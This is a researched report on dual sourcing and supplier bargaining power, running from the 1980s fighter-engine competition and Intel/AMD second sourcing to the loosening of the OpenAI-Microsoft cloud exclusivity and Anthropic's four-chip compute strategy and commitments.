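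The F110 would have cost more as a second source without some luck. In 1981 President Reagan revived the B-1 bomber, whose GE engines had the same core as the F110, so the two engines could share parts, tools and repair depots. According to an Air Force colonel whom Drewes cites, the F110 wouldn't have been competitive otherwise.

The prospect of a rival changed Pratt's terms before GE had sold the Air Force any F110s. In December 1982 Pratt offered almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with warranties, after refusing to offer such terms in 1977 and 1978. It said the offer would save the government about $3 billion. The Air Force turned it down because it expected to do better in a formal competition, and because some of the warranties would start only after the government had paid to finish certain improvements.

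In May 1983 the Air Force asked both companies to bid for about 2,000 engines over six years. Each had to name prices for 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the order. The Air Force wanted a general warranty of three years or 1,000 flight hours, and one of eight years or 3,000 cycles of tactical use on the parts that wore out fastest. It also demanded the technical data needed to buy spare parts elsewhere. Pratt made only about a fifth of the F100's parts itself and added a margin to the price of the rest. In one case it had quoted $2,469 for a nozzle assembly that a small New York company offered for $1,395.

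GE's warranty got cheaper as GE's share of the order fell. But if the Air Force bought even one engine fewer than the full quantity from Pratt, the price of Pratt's warranty jumped to about three times what the Air Force expected the covered repairs to cost. Pratt seems to have been trying to block a split award. It almost got nothing, because GE's bid for the whole order was also competitive.

In February 1984 the Air Force gave GE 120 of the 160 engines on offer for fiscal 1985, and Pratt the other 40. Pratt also had an earlier order for 120, so it still built more than half of that year's engines. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that splitting the order cost more than giving it all to either company. The Air Force paid extra to keep two suppliers and expected to recover the money through lower bids later.

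The companies then competed again every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders* reported that Pratt's share rose to 46% in fiscal 1986 and slipped to 44% the next year. By fiscal 1990 Pratt was ahead, with 138 engines to GE's 93, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*. These shifts are a reason to doubt that the two had settled into comfortably sharing the orders, as theorists worry suppliers will, though they don't rule it out. Decades later the Air Force asked both companies to bid for engines for a new version of the F-15, and GE won a contract that Defense Daily valued at up to nearly $1.6 billion.

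### What the split saved

Sullivan (2007), in *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO testimony to Congress, reported the Air Force's own figures for the first four years. Buying the engines cost nearly 30% less than the programme's baseline estimate, operating and supporting them cost about 16% less, and the total saving was about 21%. The baseline is a forecast that nobody can now check. The government was also paying to improve the F100, so some of that improvement might have happened without GE. Woolsey (2007), testifying for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, put the savings from past engine competitions at 11 to 18%. In talking points from 2006, which Bolkcom quotes, Pratt claimed there was no evidence of any saving, but it had an interest in preventing a second engine for another aircraft.

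The engines clearly got better. Both companies guaranteed twice the durability of the existing F100, and pilots no longer had to worry about moving the throttle quickly. The Air Force expected maintenance hours and engine removals to fall by 30 to 50%, although Drewes was writing too early to know whether they did. According to Bolkcom, most studies of the contest conclude that the Air Force mainly wanted a more responsive supplier, and that saving money was secondary.

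Both engines were modest changes to existing designs. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) lists the resulting low technical risk among the reasons for the programmes' exceptional success. The case is therefore better evidence for bringing in a company that already has a nearly suitable product than for creating a competitor from nothing.

The companies' different designs also helped. When the Navy wanted a second source for another GE engine, the F404, it hired Pratt to build copies from GE's drawings. Officials told Sullivan that this made the suppliers somewhat more responsive but gave neither a reason to improve the design.

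### The F-35's second engine

Congress wanted to repeat the experiment with the F-35, a single-engine fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marines. Pratt built the main engine, the F135, while GE and Rolls-Royce developed the F136. Either engine had to fit any version of the aircraft. The Pentagon supported the plan for a decade, then tried to cancel the F136 in every budget from fiscal 2007. Congress kept restoring the money until 2011, and GE and Rolls-Royce abandoned the F136 that December.

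In 2007 three official studies used the same data to estimate how large the savings from competition would have to be to pay for the second engine, and they reached very different answers.

| Study | Extra cost of a second engine | Saving needed if the companies compete only to sell engines | Saving needed if they also compete on operation and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (Sullivan) | $3.6–4.5 billion, in 2002 dollars | no figure | 10.3–12.3% |
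| Institute for Defense Analyses (Woolsey) | $8.8 billion, in 2006 dollars | 40% | 18% |
| Pentagon's cost analysis group (Bolkcom) | no figure | could not break even | 25.6% |

GAO expected the F135 to cost another $53.4 billion, of which $31.6 billion was for sustaining aircraft in service. A competition to sell engines alone would therefore not affect most of the cost. GAO counted savings on maintenance and thought the target reasonable given the 1980s figures. But the Pentagon hadn't usually combined purchase and maintenance in one competition, and the 18% target in Woolsey's testimony was at the top of what past competitions had achieved.

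GAO's upper figure of $4.5 billion was for an even split, which loses more of the savings that come with experience. Its lower figure was for a 70/30 split. The Air Force had faced the same loss of savings in 1984, but its second supplier could share equipment with a bomber programme. The F136 came from an engine that had lost the competition for the F-22.

Supporters of the F136 had a better argument than price, which was that a single flaw could ground most of the country's fighters, because the F135 was derived from the F-22's engine and the same company made both. Two Pentagon advisory groups, in 1998 and 2002, thought the cost savings would be marginal but still recommended a second engine to improve readiness and the suppliers' behaviour. The Pentagon replied that other aircraft flew safely with one type of engine and that it needed the money for more urgent things. Its acquisition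 chief, Ashton Carter, said it hadn't been able to substantiate the savings, while a congressman who had seen the same analysis called the decision "a pretty close call", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Pentagon's side of the calculation also had problems. GAO complained in 2006 that officials had considered only the savings on buying engines and ignored those on supporting them. In 2010 the Pentagon said that making the F136 competitive would take another $2.9 billion, but GAO (2010) pointed out that this was a rough projection based largely on 2007 data. Cancellation was defensible if judged only on money. The second engine may still have been worth buying as insurance, but none of the three break-even calculations included the cost of a grounded fleet.

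### Intel, AMD and the 386

Computer makers also wanted a second supplier for their chips, and in the 1970s and early 1980s chip companies routinely arranged one. Chip factories were unreliable, so a buyer that built its product around one company's chip risked having nothing to sell. Intel veterans interviewed for the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor* recalled about a dozen second sources for the company's 8085 processor. Intel gave some of them its masks, the templates for printing the circuits, because customers wanted an identical part.

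IBM was the important customer for Intel's next processor, the 8086. IBM and other computer makers wanted more than one supplier, so Intel was eager to have AMD (now a maker of AI chips) produce it too. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the two companies signed an agreement in 1982 to exchange products of equal value over the years, with each product given points for its complexity. AMD could earn the right to make Intel's later processors by designing chips that Intel wanted.

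Theory predicts that a supplier will invite a competitor in roughly this situation. Computer makers were still choosing processors for new designs, and a second source made it safer to choose Intel's. By the time the 386 arrived in the mid-1980s, customers owned a great deal of software that ran only on Intel's designs. Intel kept the 386 to itself, except for a licence that let IBM, the largest buyer, make some of the chips it used internally. Smaller buyers had no second source.

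Intel gave a different reason. It said AMD had no acceptable product to exchange by 1987 and wouldn't have one for at least two years, according to a passage quoted in Vice's *The subtext of the trademark battle over Intel's numbers*. An arbitrator partly agreed, ruling in 1990 that AMD hadn't earned the 386 but that Intel had broken parts of the agreement, including the duty to deal in good faith. Both explanations can be true, because Intel would probably have been less strict about points if it had still needed a second source to win customers.

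AMD meanwhile developed its own version of the chip. In 1992 the arbitrator gave AMD permanent royalty-free rights to sell that version and $15.3 million in damages, compared with the $2.27 billion AMD had demanded, according to Tech Monitor. Intel challenged the award, and the Supreme Court of California didn't settle the matter until late December 1994. By then Intel was selling the Pentium, which was two generations newer, and observers expected the ruling to have little effect on the market.

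Computer makers had relied on a contract between their suppliers that they couldn't enforce themselves. Its points system gave Intel a lawful way to stop sharing when the computer makers most needed it to continue. A buyer in that position would be better protected if its own purchase contract named the later products a second source could make.

### Whether to ignore the cost of switching

The US government was similarly dependent on its mainframe suppliers. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, examined which vendors federal agencies chose. An agency was likely to buy from a company that had already supplied it. Compatibility between the new machine and the agency's existing ones also had a separate effect, which explained most of IBM's apparent disadvantage with federal agencies. Some of IBM's product lines were incompatible with each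 other, so an agency replacing an old IBM system might have to convert its programs even if it stayed with IBM, which left IBM hardly better placed than its rivals. The findings don't show what agencies paid, and an agency might have stayed with a vendor simply because it was satisfied.

In the late 1970s, agencies complained that the General Services Administration, which oversaw federal computer purchases, ignored these conversion costs when it compared bids. Having to rewrite programs can make a low-priced computer expensive. But *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1989) showed that the rule for comparing bids also affects what companies bid, and found the arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient.

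Suppose a system costs the existing supplier 100 to provide and costs a rival either 95 or 105, with equal probability. Switching to the rival would cost the agency another 20. If the agency counts this switching cost when comparing bids, the existing supplier always wins by bidding just under 115 or 125, and the agency pays 120 on average. If the agency ignores it, a rival at 95 wins by bidding just under 100, and the agency pays 120 including the switch. A rival at 105 loses, but the existing supplier has to bid just under 105 to beat it. Ignoring the switching cost therefore lowers the agency's average payment to 112.5.

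The agency saves 7.5 even though it sometimes makes an expensive switch. But if the rival's cost is certain to be 95, ignoring the cost of conversion raises what the agency pays from 115 to 120.

An AI lab would find this policy hard to copy. Once the bids are in, the buyer is tempted to count the switching cost despite the policy, because it will have to pay it. A separate agency with published rules can resist that temptation. A lab's engineers will say how much work a new chip family would take, and the existing supplier knows the lab will listen. The lab would probably do better to reduce the switching cost.

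### What the statistics show

Individual cases may be famous because they went well, so it helps to look at many purchases. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, followed a set of American tactical missiles over time. The Pentagon had chosen which missiles to buy from two companies, and if it chose those already in trouble, a simple comparison could wrongly attribute their problems to dual sourcing. Lyon found that the Pentagon tended to bring in a second company after the first had quality problems, and in markets where suppliers would find it hard to collude, but not because costs were high. After he corrected for this selection, dual sourcing significantly reduced what the government paid.

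*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, an earlier version of the research, found no apparent savings from dual sourcing simple missiles. For the average complex missile, a second producer made learning faster but lost some economies of scale, and unit costs were lower only by the seventh year of dual sourcing. The paper left open whether the savings were enough to cover the cost of transferring the technology and any loss of research by the original developer.

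*A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), from Virginia Tech, examined prices for four missile programmes and concluded that dual sourcing had lost money on all of them. Production rate explained much of the difference in the companies' prices. Four programmes are too few to overturn Lyon's result, but a buyer with small orders should take them seriously.

Mergers allow the opposite test because they remove alternatives. The five largest defence contractors received 21.7% of the Pentagon's contract dollars in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018). In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2018; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020), Carril and Duggan used the mergers to estimate how concentration affected military purchasing.

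The Pentagon awarded a larger share of its spending without competition or after receiving only one bid. It also moved from fixed-price contracts towards cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays whatever the work costs plus a margin. Yet Carril and Duggan found no evidence that large weapon systems became significantly more expensive or that spending rose in the affected markets. They infer that the government kept prices down through its power as a buyer, since it is often the only customer.

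That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the lack of an observed price increase, and a modest increase could have gone undetected. The shift in contract type also matters because the buyer bears the risk of overruns under a cost-plus contract, so its position can worsen before its average bill rises.

### What AI developers can copy

The Pentagon could wait, because an engine maker that lost its order had few other buyers for a fighter engine. Foreign air forces often followed the Pentagon's choice, as Israel and Turkey did when they picked the F110 for new F-16s after the 1984 award. An AI lab that refuses a price for chips may see a competitor take them. Chip suppliers have many large customers, so the reassuring result on defence mergers shouldn't be applied to AI chips.

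The Air Force also had more time than an AI lab would. It bought fighter engines of the same basic design for decades, long enough to recover nearly $1 billion in development costs. If a second source needs seven years to become cheaper, as with Lyon's complex missiles, the savings will come after several generations of AI chips. A lab can still benefit, but only if its investment in the second supplier remains useful for the next chip. That may be true of software that runs on both suppliers' products, but probably not of tuning for one particular chip.

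Governments can also insist on rights that private buyers rarely get. The Air Force demanded unlimited use of the data for buying spare parts, and the Navy could have Pratt build GE's engine. A lab cannot give Nvidia's chip designs to AMD to copy. It has more control in other purchases, such as data, where it can require the vendor to hand over the tasks, instructions and marking schemes along with the finished data so that another vendor can continue the work.

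Much of what worked for the Air Force didn't depend on being the only buyer or on the product changing slowly. The Air Force tested the GE engine in an F-16 before asking for bids, and it made both companies quote prices for several possible shares of the order, so Pratt couldn't hide what it would charge for a smaller one. A lab could do both with chips or cloud capacity. It should also look for moments like the one that hurt IBM in mainframes, when a supplier's new product requires customers to rewrite their software anyway. Moving to a rival then costs little more than staying, so the supplier has the most reason to offer good terms.

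## OpenAI and Microsoft: from one cloud supplier to several

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft. By October 2026 it had contracts with several of Microsoft's competitors. Amazon was also selling OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and Google was starting to. To allow this, OpenAI and Microsoft loosened the original contract three times, and Microsoft received something in return each time.

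The contract covered who could supply OpenAI with computing power and which clouds could offer its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Microsoft's cloud is called Azure.

| Period | Who could supply OpenAI's computing | Which clouds could offer its API |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2025 | Microsoft | Azure |
| January to October 2025 | Microsoft had first claim on new capacity | Azure |
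| October 2025 to April 2026 | Anyone | Azure, except for US national security customers |
| From April 2026 | Anyone | Any cloud, but new products normally reach Azure first |

### Exclusive supply from 2019

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI when it was a small research lab, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI made Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider", which the companies confirmed in 2023. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, found that OpenAI had to move its software to Azure, and that changes in its public code suggested it was still doing so 17 months later. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI.

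Both sides had therefore made investments specific to the relationship, but Microsoft stood to lose less if they split. It could keep using OpenAI's technology even if the lab collapsed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said so in November 2023: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money, had agreed not to use another cloud, and could have needed more than a year to move its software again.

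Microsoft was in a weaker position because it couldn't supply enough computing capacity. In July 2024 it told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Ámbito says the relationship became tense as OpenAI's needs outgrew what Microsoft could provide. Microsoft also owned a share of OpenAI's future profits, so it would lose money if a chip shortage held OpenAI back. The first term the companies dropped was Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity.

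### What the FTC found

The FTC can order companies to hand over internal documents for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Its staff published their findings a year later, but left out many details to protect trade secrets and often didn't name the company they were describing.

More than one of the partnerships restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud providers. In at least one case, the developer effectively couldn't release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud. Such a clause gives customers less reason to buy from the developer directly, which weakens its in-house option.

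The cloud companies also required the developers they invested in to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Staff thought a developer might accept a longer commitment than it otherwise would, because it needed the investment as well as the computers. In return, developers got discounts, some much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, though staff couldn't compare them with what other big customers had negotiated privately.

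Staff also found technical barriers to leaving. Amazon and Google rent their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips has to change both cloud and chip if it leaves. This was less of a problem for OpenAI because other clouds also rented out Nvidia chips. Fees for moving stored data could add to the cost of switching.

Cloud companies received confidential figures on their partners' finances and future needs, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball". A supplier with this information can judge whether a developer could afford to leave, so the developer will find it hard to bluff in negotiations.

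The staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned against applying the findings to other partnerships. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by one other commissioner, supported part of the report and dissented from the rest.

### How a right of first refusal keeps rivals away

Four days after the FTC released the study, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was replacing its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal. It also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training, but kept its exclusivity on the API. In return, OpenAI made "a new, large Azure commitment". According to GeekWire, the change allowed OpenAI to go ahead with Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and others that it announced the same day.

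A right of first refusal lets the buyer collect offers from anyone, but a rival wins only the business that the incumbent doesn't want. Suppose a block of capacity will cost any cloud either 60 or 90 to provide, with equal probability, depending on how OpenAI uses it. Microsoft knows which it will be because it has run OpenAI's work for years. A rival knows only the odds, so it offers a price of 80, slightly above the average cost of 75. Microsoft will match that offer if the cost is 60 and decline if it is 90, so the rival wins only when it would lose 10.

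If the cost is 60, Microsoft matches the rival's offer and earns 20. If the cost is 90, Microsoft lets the rival have the work, and the rival loses 10. A higher price doesn't help the rival, because Microsoft will match any price above the true cost. Since no offer can earn the rival a profit and preparing one is expensive, the rival does better not to bid, which leaves OpenAI with no competing offer to show Microsoft.

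Without the right, Microsoft would have to name its price before seeing the rival's. It would sometimes ask too much and lose profitable work, so rivals would have a reason to compete.

A rival with a real advantage will still bid. If it can do the work for 50, an offer just under 60 wins whatever Microsoft's cost is and earns the rival almost 10. It can also bid safely if it knows that Microsoft can't match the offer because it has no spare capacity. This was probably usually the case in 2025, when OpenAI was also buying from Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to customers.

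Techzine's *OpenAI also adds Google as a cloud partner* reported that OpenAI and Google agreed a deal in May 2025, and that insiders said the Microsoft contract had long delayed it. Google had computers that OpenAI wanted to rent, but they were not a usable outside option until Microsoft relaxed its terms.

By mid-2025 OpenAI could survive a dispute with Microsoft over new capacity by buying more from these suppliers. But it still couldn't offer its API through them, and it needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise itself as a more conventional company. The next changes were part of the terms on which Microsoft gave that consent.

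### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's for-profit arm capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI wanted to remove the cap and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ámbito describes almost a year of difficult negotiations with Microsoft.

Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October that it had given up the right of first refusal and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and its licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure, but OpenAI could sell its other products on any cloud.

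OpenAI also gave up a less obvious source of bargaining power. Some of Microsoft's rights, including its exclusive hold on the API, lasted only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks. An independent panel now had to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, so OpenAI could no longer threaten to end those rights simply by declaring it. Microsoft's licence would also cover models that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI.

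In November OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, AWS. This was only about 15% of the $250 billion it had newly committed to spend on Azure, but it made the largest cloud company an OpenAI supplier. If OpenAI fell out with Microsoft, it could buy all its additional computing from AWS, Google or Oracle, although it would still owe Microsoft the Azure purchases. Microsoft would still have its licence, and its new contract with OpenAI also let it pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Microsoft could no longer stop OpenAI from buying elsewhere, so the remaining dispute was about OpenAI's sales.

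### Amazon, the threat of a lawsuit and the April amendment

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a broader partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 陆 (2026) describes this as part of a shift from an exclusive relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft to one in which they also compete. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement that their October terms hadn't changed.

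In March, news outlets reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal. Microsoft had an argument under the October contract if Amazon was going to offer what amounted to an API product, but both companies had good reasons to settle. Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would bear about a quarter of any loss in OpenAI's value from a long court case. It would also be suing one of its biggest customers. Even if Microsoft lost, the lawsuit could have delayed OpenAI's sales through Amazon for months.

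On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud. New products would still reach Azure first unless Microsoft couldn't support them and chose not to. Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), the analyst Mary Jo Foley noted that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. OpenAI had therefore arranged alternatives before Microsoft agreed to let it use them fully.

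*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on 28 July, almost certainly repeats the news of April's contract change, although it reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again". The terms it describes are the same as April's, and it doesn't mention a new agreement. Reports from October also date the end of exclusivity to April.

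On 21 October OpenAI and Google said that Google Cloud would offer OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, in the coming weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal* reported that selected business customers were already getting access, and that Amazon had begun offering OpenAI's models earlier in the year. Companies often commit to spending a set amount with one cloud provider. Google's customers will be able to count OpenAI purchases towards that commitment, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. Exclusivity had made it harder for OpenAI to reach these customers, while its rival Anthropic was already selling to them through both Amazon and Google.

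OpenAI can now respond to a dispute with Microsoft by moving new computing work and some of its sales elsewhere. Microsoft can sell its computing capacity to others and keep using OpenAI's models until 2033. The companies are most likely to negotiate next over Azure's early access to new products and the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030.

### Microsoft's own alternatives

Microsoft was also preparing to rely less on OpenAI. It released seven of its own models in June 2026, for tasks including coding, image editing and speech, and it has invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, according to 陆. It also buys from Anthropic and has put Claude models into parts of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

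Microsoft's own models don't have to match OpenAI's yet, because the licence gives Microsoft several years to improve them. Meanwhile, it can send a task to Claude or an in-house model if that works better or costs less. Its in-house models are therefore useful well before they could replace OpenAI's completely.

Microsoft would find it much harder to replace OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising. In the year to June, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cited an estimate that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The estimate is rough, because Microsoft doesn't publish a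 full-year figure for AI revenue and the $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments as well as its cloud bills.

While computing power is scarce, Microsoft could rent the same chips to other customers, so losing some of OpenAI's business might not hurt it much today. If demand fell, Microsoft could be left with many data centres that nobody else wanted. The Azure commitment moves part of that risk to OpenAI.

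### Why Microsoft gave up exclusivity

Regulatory pressure is the least convincing explanation. The FTC released its study only days before the terms first changed, but a project as large as Stargate must have been in preparation for much longer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also reviewed the partnership and decided in March 2025 that it didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Regulators may still have had some effect, since Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the relationship.

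Microsoft's shortage of capacity explains the first change better. Microsoft let other companies supply computing power, which it couldn't provide fast enough, but kept the API, which it could sell without help. It also profits when OpenAI grows using other companies' computers. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), TechCrunch has reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed this. If that is right and Oracle's data centres helped OpenAI earn another $10 billion, Microsoft would receive $2 billion without building anything.

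Microsoft may also have wanted to limit its own spending on OpenAI's expansion. It probably wanted business that OpenAI had firmly committed to and was willing to let other clouds take on the riskier growth. If it had simply wanted less of OpenAI's business, it wouldn't have asked for another $250 billion of it in October 2025.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, which explains why so many terms changed together that October and why OpenAI gave up so much. But that need gave Microsoft bargaining power, so it can't by itself explain why Microsoft made concessions. Microsoft also wanted a deal, because the old structure limited its profits; FTC staff cited a reported cap of $92 billion. OpenAI knew that Microsoft would lose a lot by blocking the restructuring permanently.

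OpenAI's alternatives seem to have mattered most in April 2026. By then Amazon had agreed to invest in OpenAI, and OpenAI had deals with two of Microsoft's cloud rivals. Microsoft's capacity problem gave it no obvious reason to let those rivals sell OpenAI's API, and it had already consented to the restructuring. Microsoft could either spend years in court defending its exclusivity or trade it for better terms elsewhere in the contract. This is an inference from the order of events, since neither company has said what it would have done without an agreement.

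### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI gets computing power for the $250 billion, and it would have bought much of that anyway. The commitment leaves OpenAI worse off by any amount Azure charges above the best price elsewhere, and by the loss of flexibility. If the same capacity were priced 5% lower elsewhere, OpenAI would pay $12.5 billion extra over the life of the commitment. It would lose more if it needed less capacity than it had promised to buy.

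OpenAI also has to keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Under the October 2025 contract, this obligation would have ended once the panel verified AGI. Since April, the obligation has run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. The total is now capped, but the companies haven't disclosed the cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models.

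OpenAI's net revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to leaked documents reported by Ámbito. Microsoft's more recent figures combine these payments with OpenAI's cloud bills, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $10 billion a quarter pays for computing power and how much OpenAI would owe even if it rented every chip from someone else.

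## Anthropic: four chip families and long compute commitments

Anthropic was already running its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia while OpenAI was still negotiating for the right to use other clouds. It added AMD chips in 2026. Few developers can move work between suppliers so easily, but Anthropic has also promised to spend about $900 billion on computing, and it must pay most of that even if it doesn't use what it ordered.

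The figures come from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the American public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it would sell shares at $83 each.

### Running four kinds of chip as one pool

Anthropic told investors that it manages its computing capacity "as a single, fungible pool", according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. Its own software sends each job to the chips that will run it most productively.

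The chips can't run the same program, so Anthropic has to prepare each model for each family. A model is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. Researchers write these operations in a general form, and a compiler translates them into instructions for one kind of chip. The compiled code is often too slow for the operations that take the most time, so engineers replace it with kernels, which are small programs that control how data move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU is no use on a Trainium chip, because the memory and arithmetic units are different.

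Engineers then have to check that the new version gives the right answers, which is hard because chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but do billions of these sums, and each family does them in a different order. Two correct versions of Claude can therefore choose different words when two words are almost equally likely. Engineers have to compare the versions over many prompts and decide how much difference to accept, and a real fault can go unnoticed if its effects fall within that margin.

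Training is harder to move to new chips than serving, as the analyst Patrick Moorhead told Business Insider. Each copy of a finished model answers customers independently, so Anthropic can put a few copies on new chips, compare their answers with those from the old chips and switch back if something is wrong. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so the network between them has to work well, and one slow part delays the rest. Each step also starts from the result of the previous one, so a small numerical error can build up for weeks before anyone notices, and there is no finished model to compare the results with.

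### What flexibility costs

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that adding a chip family used to take the company six to 12 months and dozens of engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reported his claim that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, did the work for AMD's MI355X chip in about three days with almost no human help. The claim covers only one Claude model and only prompt processing, when the model reads a request before answering. Brown was also speaking to investors. But OpenAI's Philippe Tillet gave a similar account at an AMD event in July, saying that one engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's newest systems.

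Even the old method was cheap for a buyer of Anthropic's size. If 40 engineers cost $1 million a year each, nine months of their work costs $30 million. A 1% price cut on Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon would save $1.1 billion. A company that spends $100 million a year on computing would save only $1 million from the same cut, which is why the analyst Gil Luria doubts that the effort is worth it for smaller firms.

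Early users of a new chip also find the supplier's mistakes. Amazon's chip designers lent Anthropic's researchers a first-generation Trainium to try over a weekend, soon after Anthropic's founding in 2021. An employee found a flaw in the compiler before the weekend was over, according to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment*. Nvidia has been improving its equivalent software since 2006, so other customers have already run into many of its faults.

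The largest drawback of using several chip families may be unreliable service. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September, when it was serving the model on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A routing mistake sent some requests to servers meant for much longer prompts, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A wrong setting on TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A bug in the TPU compiler sometimes excluded the most likely next word from Claude's options, partly because different parts of the program used different numerical precision.

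The faults were hard to diagnose because they overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. The routing mistake could have happened on a single chip family, so only the other two faults are reasons not to use several. Even so, customers got worse answers for weeks, and Anthropic has since added a fourth family that it also has to check.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for chips and data centres. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total isn't firm, either because someone has a right to terminate or because the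 deal depends on financing, buildings or regulatory approval. The total excludes $125–150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

The amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

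Earlier reports gave lower totals because they counted different things. CNA's September figure of $518 billion was what Anthropic then expected to spend with six partners. In October Anthropic blacked out its total, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Downing estimated about $800 billion and MarketWatch $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warned that MarketWatch's figure mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen. The rise to $895.4 billion a week later therefore does not measure what Anthropic bought that week.

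The table uses the latest amount for each supplier.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? | Must it pay for capacity it doesn't use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161 billion | not reported | only after a default | yes, as rent |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google | yes |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from March 2027 | until the notice runs out |
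| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon | yes |
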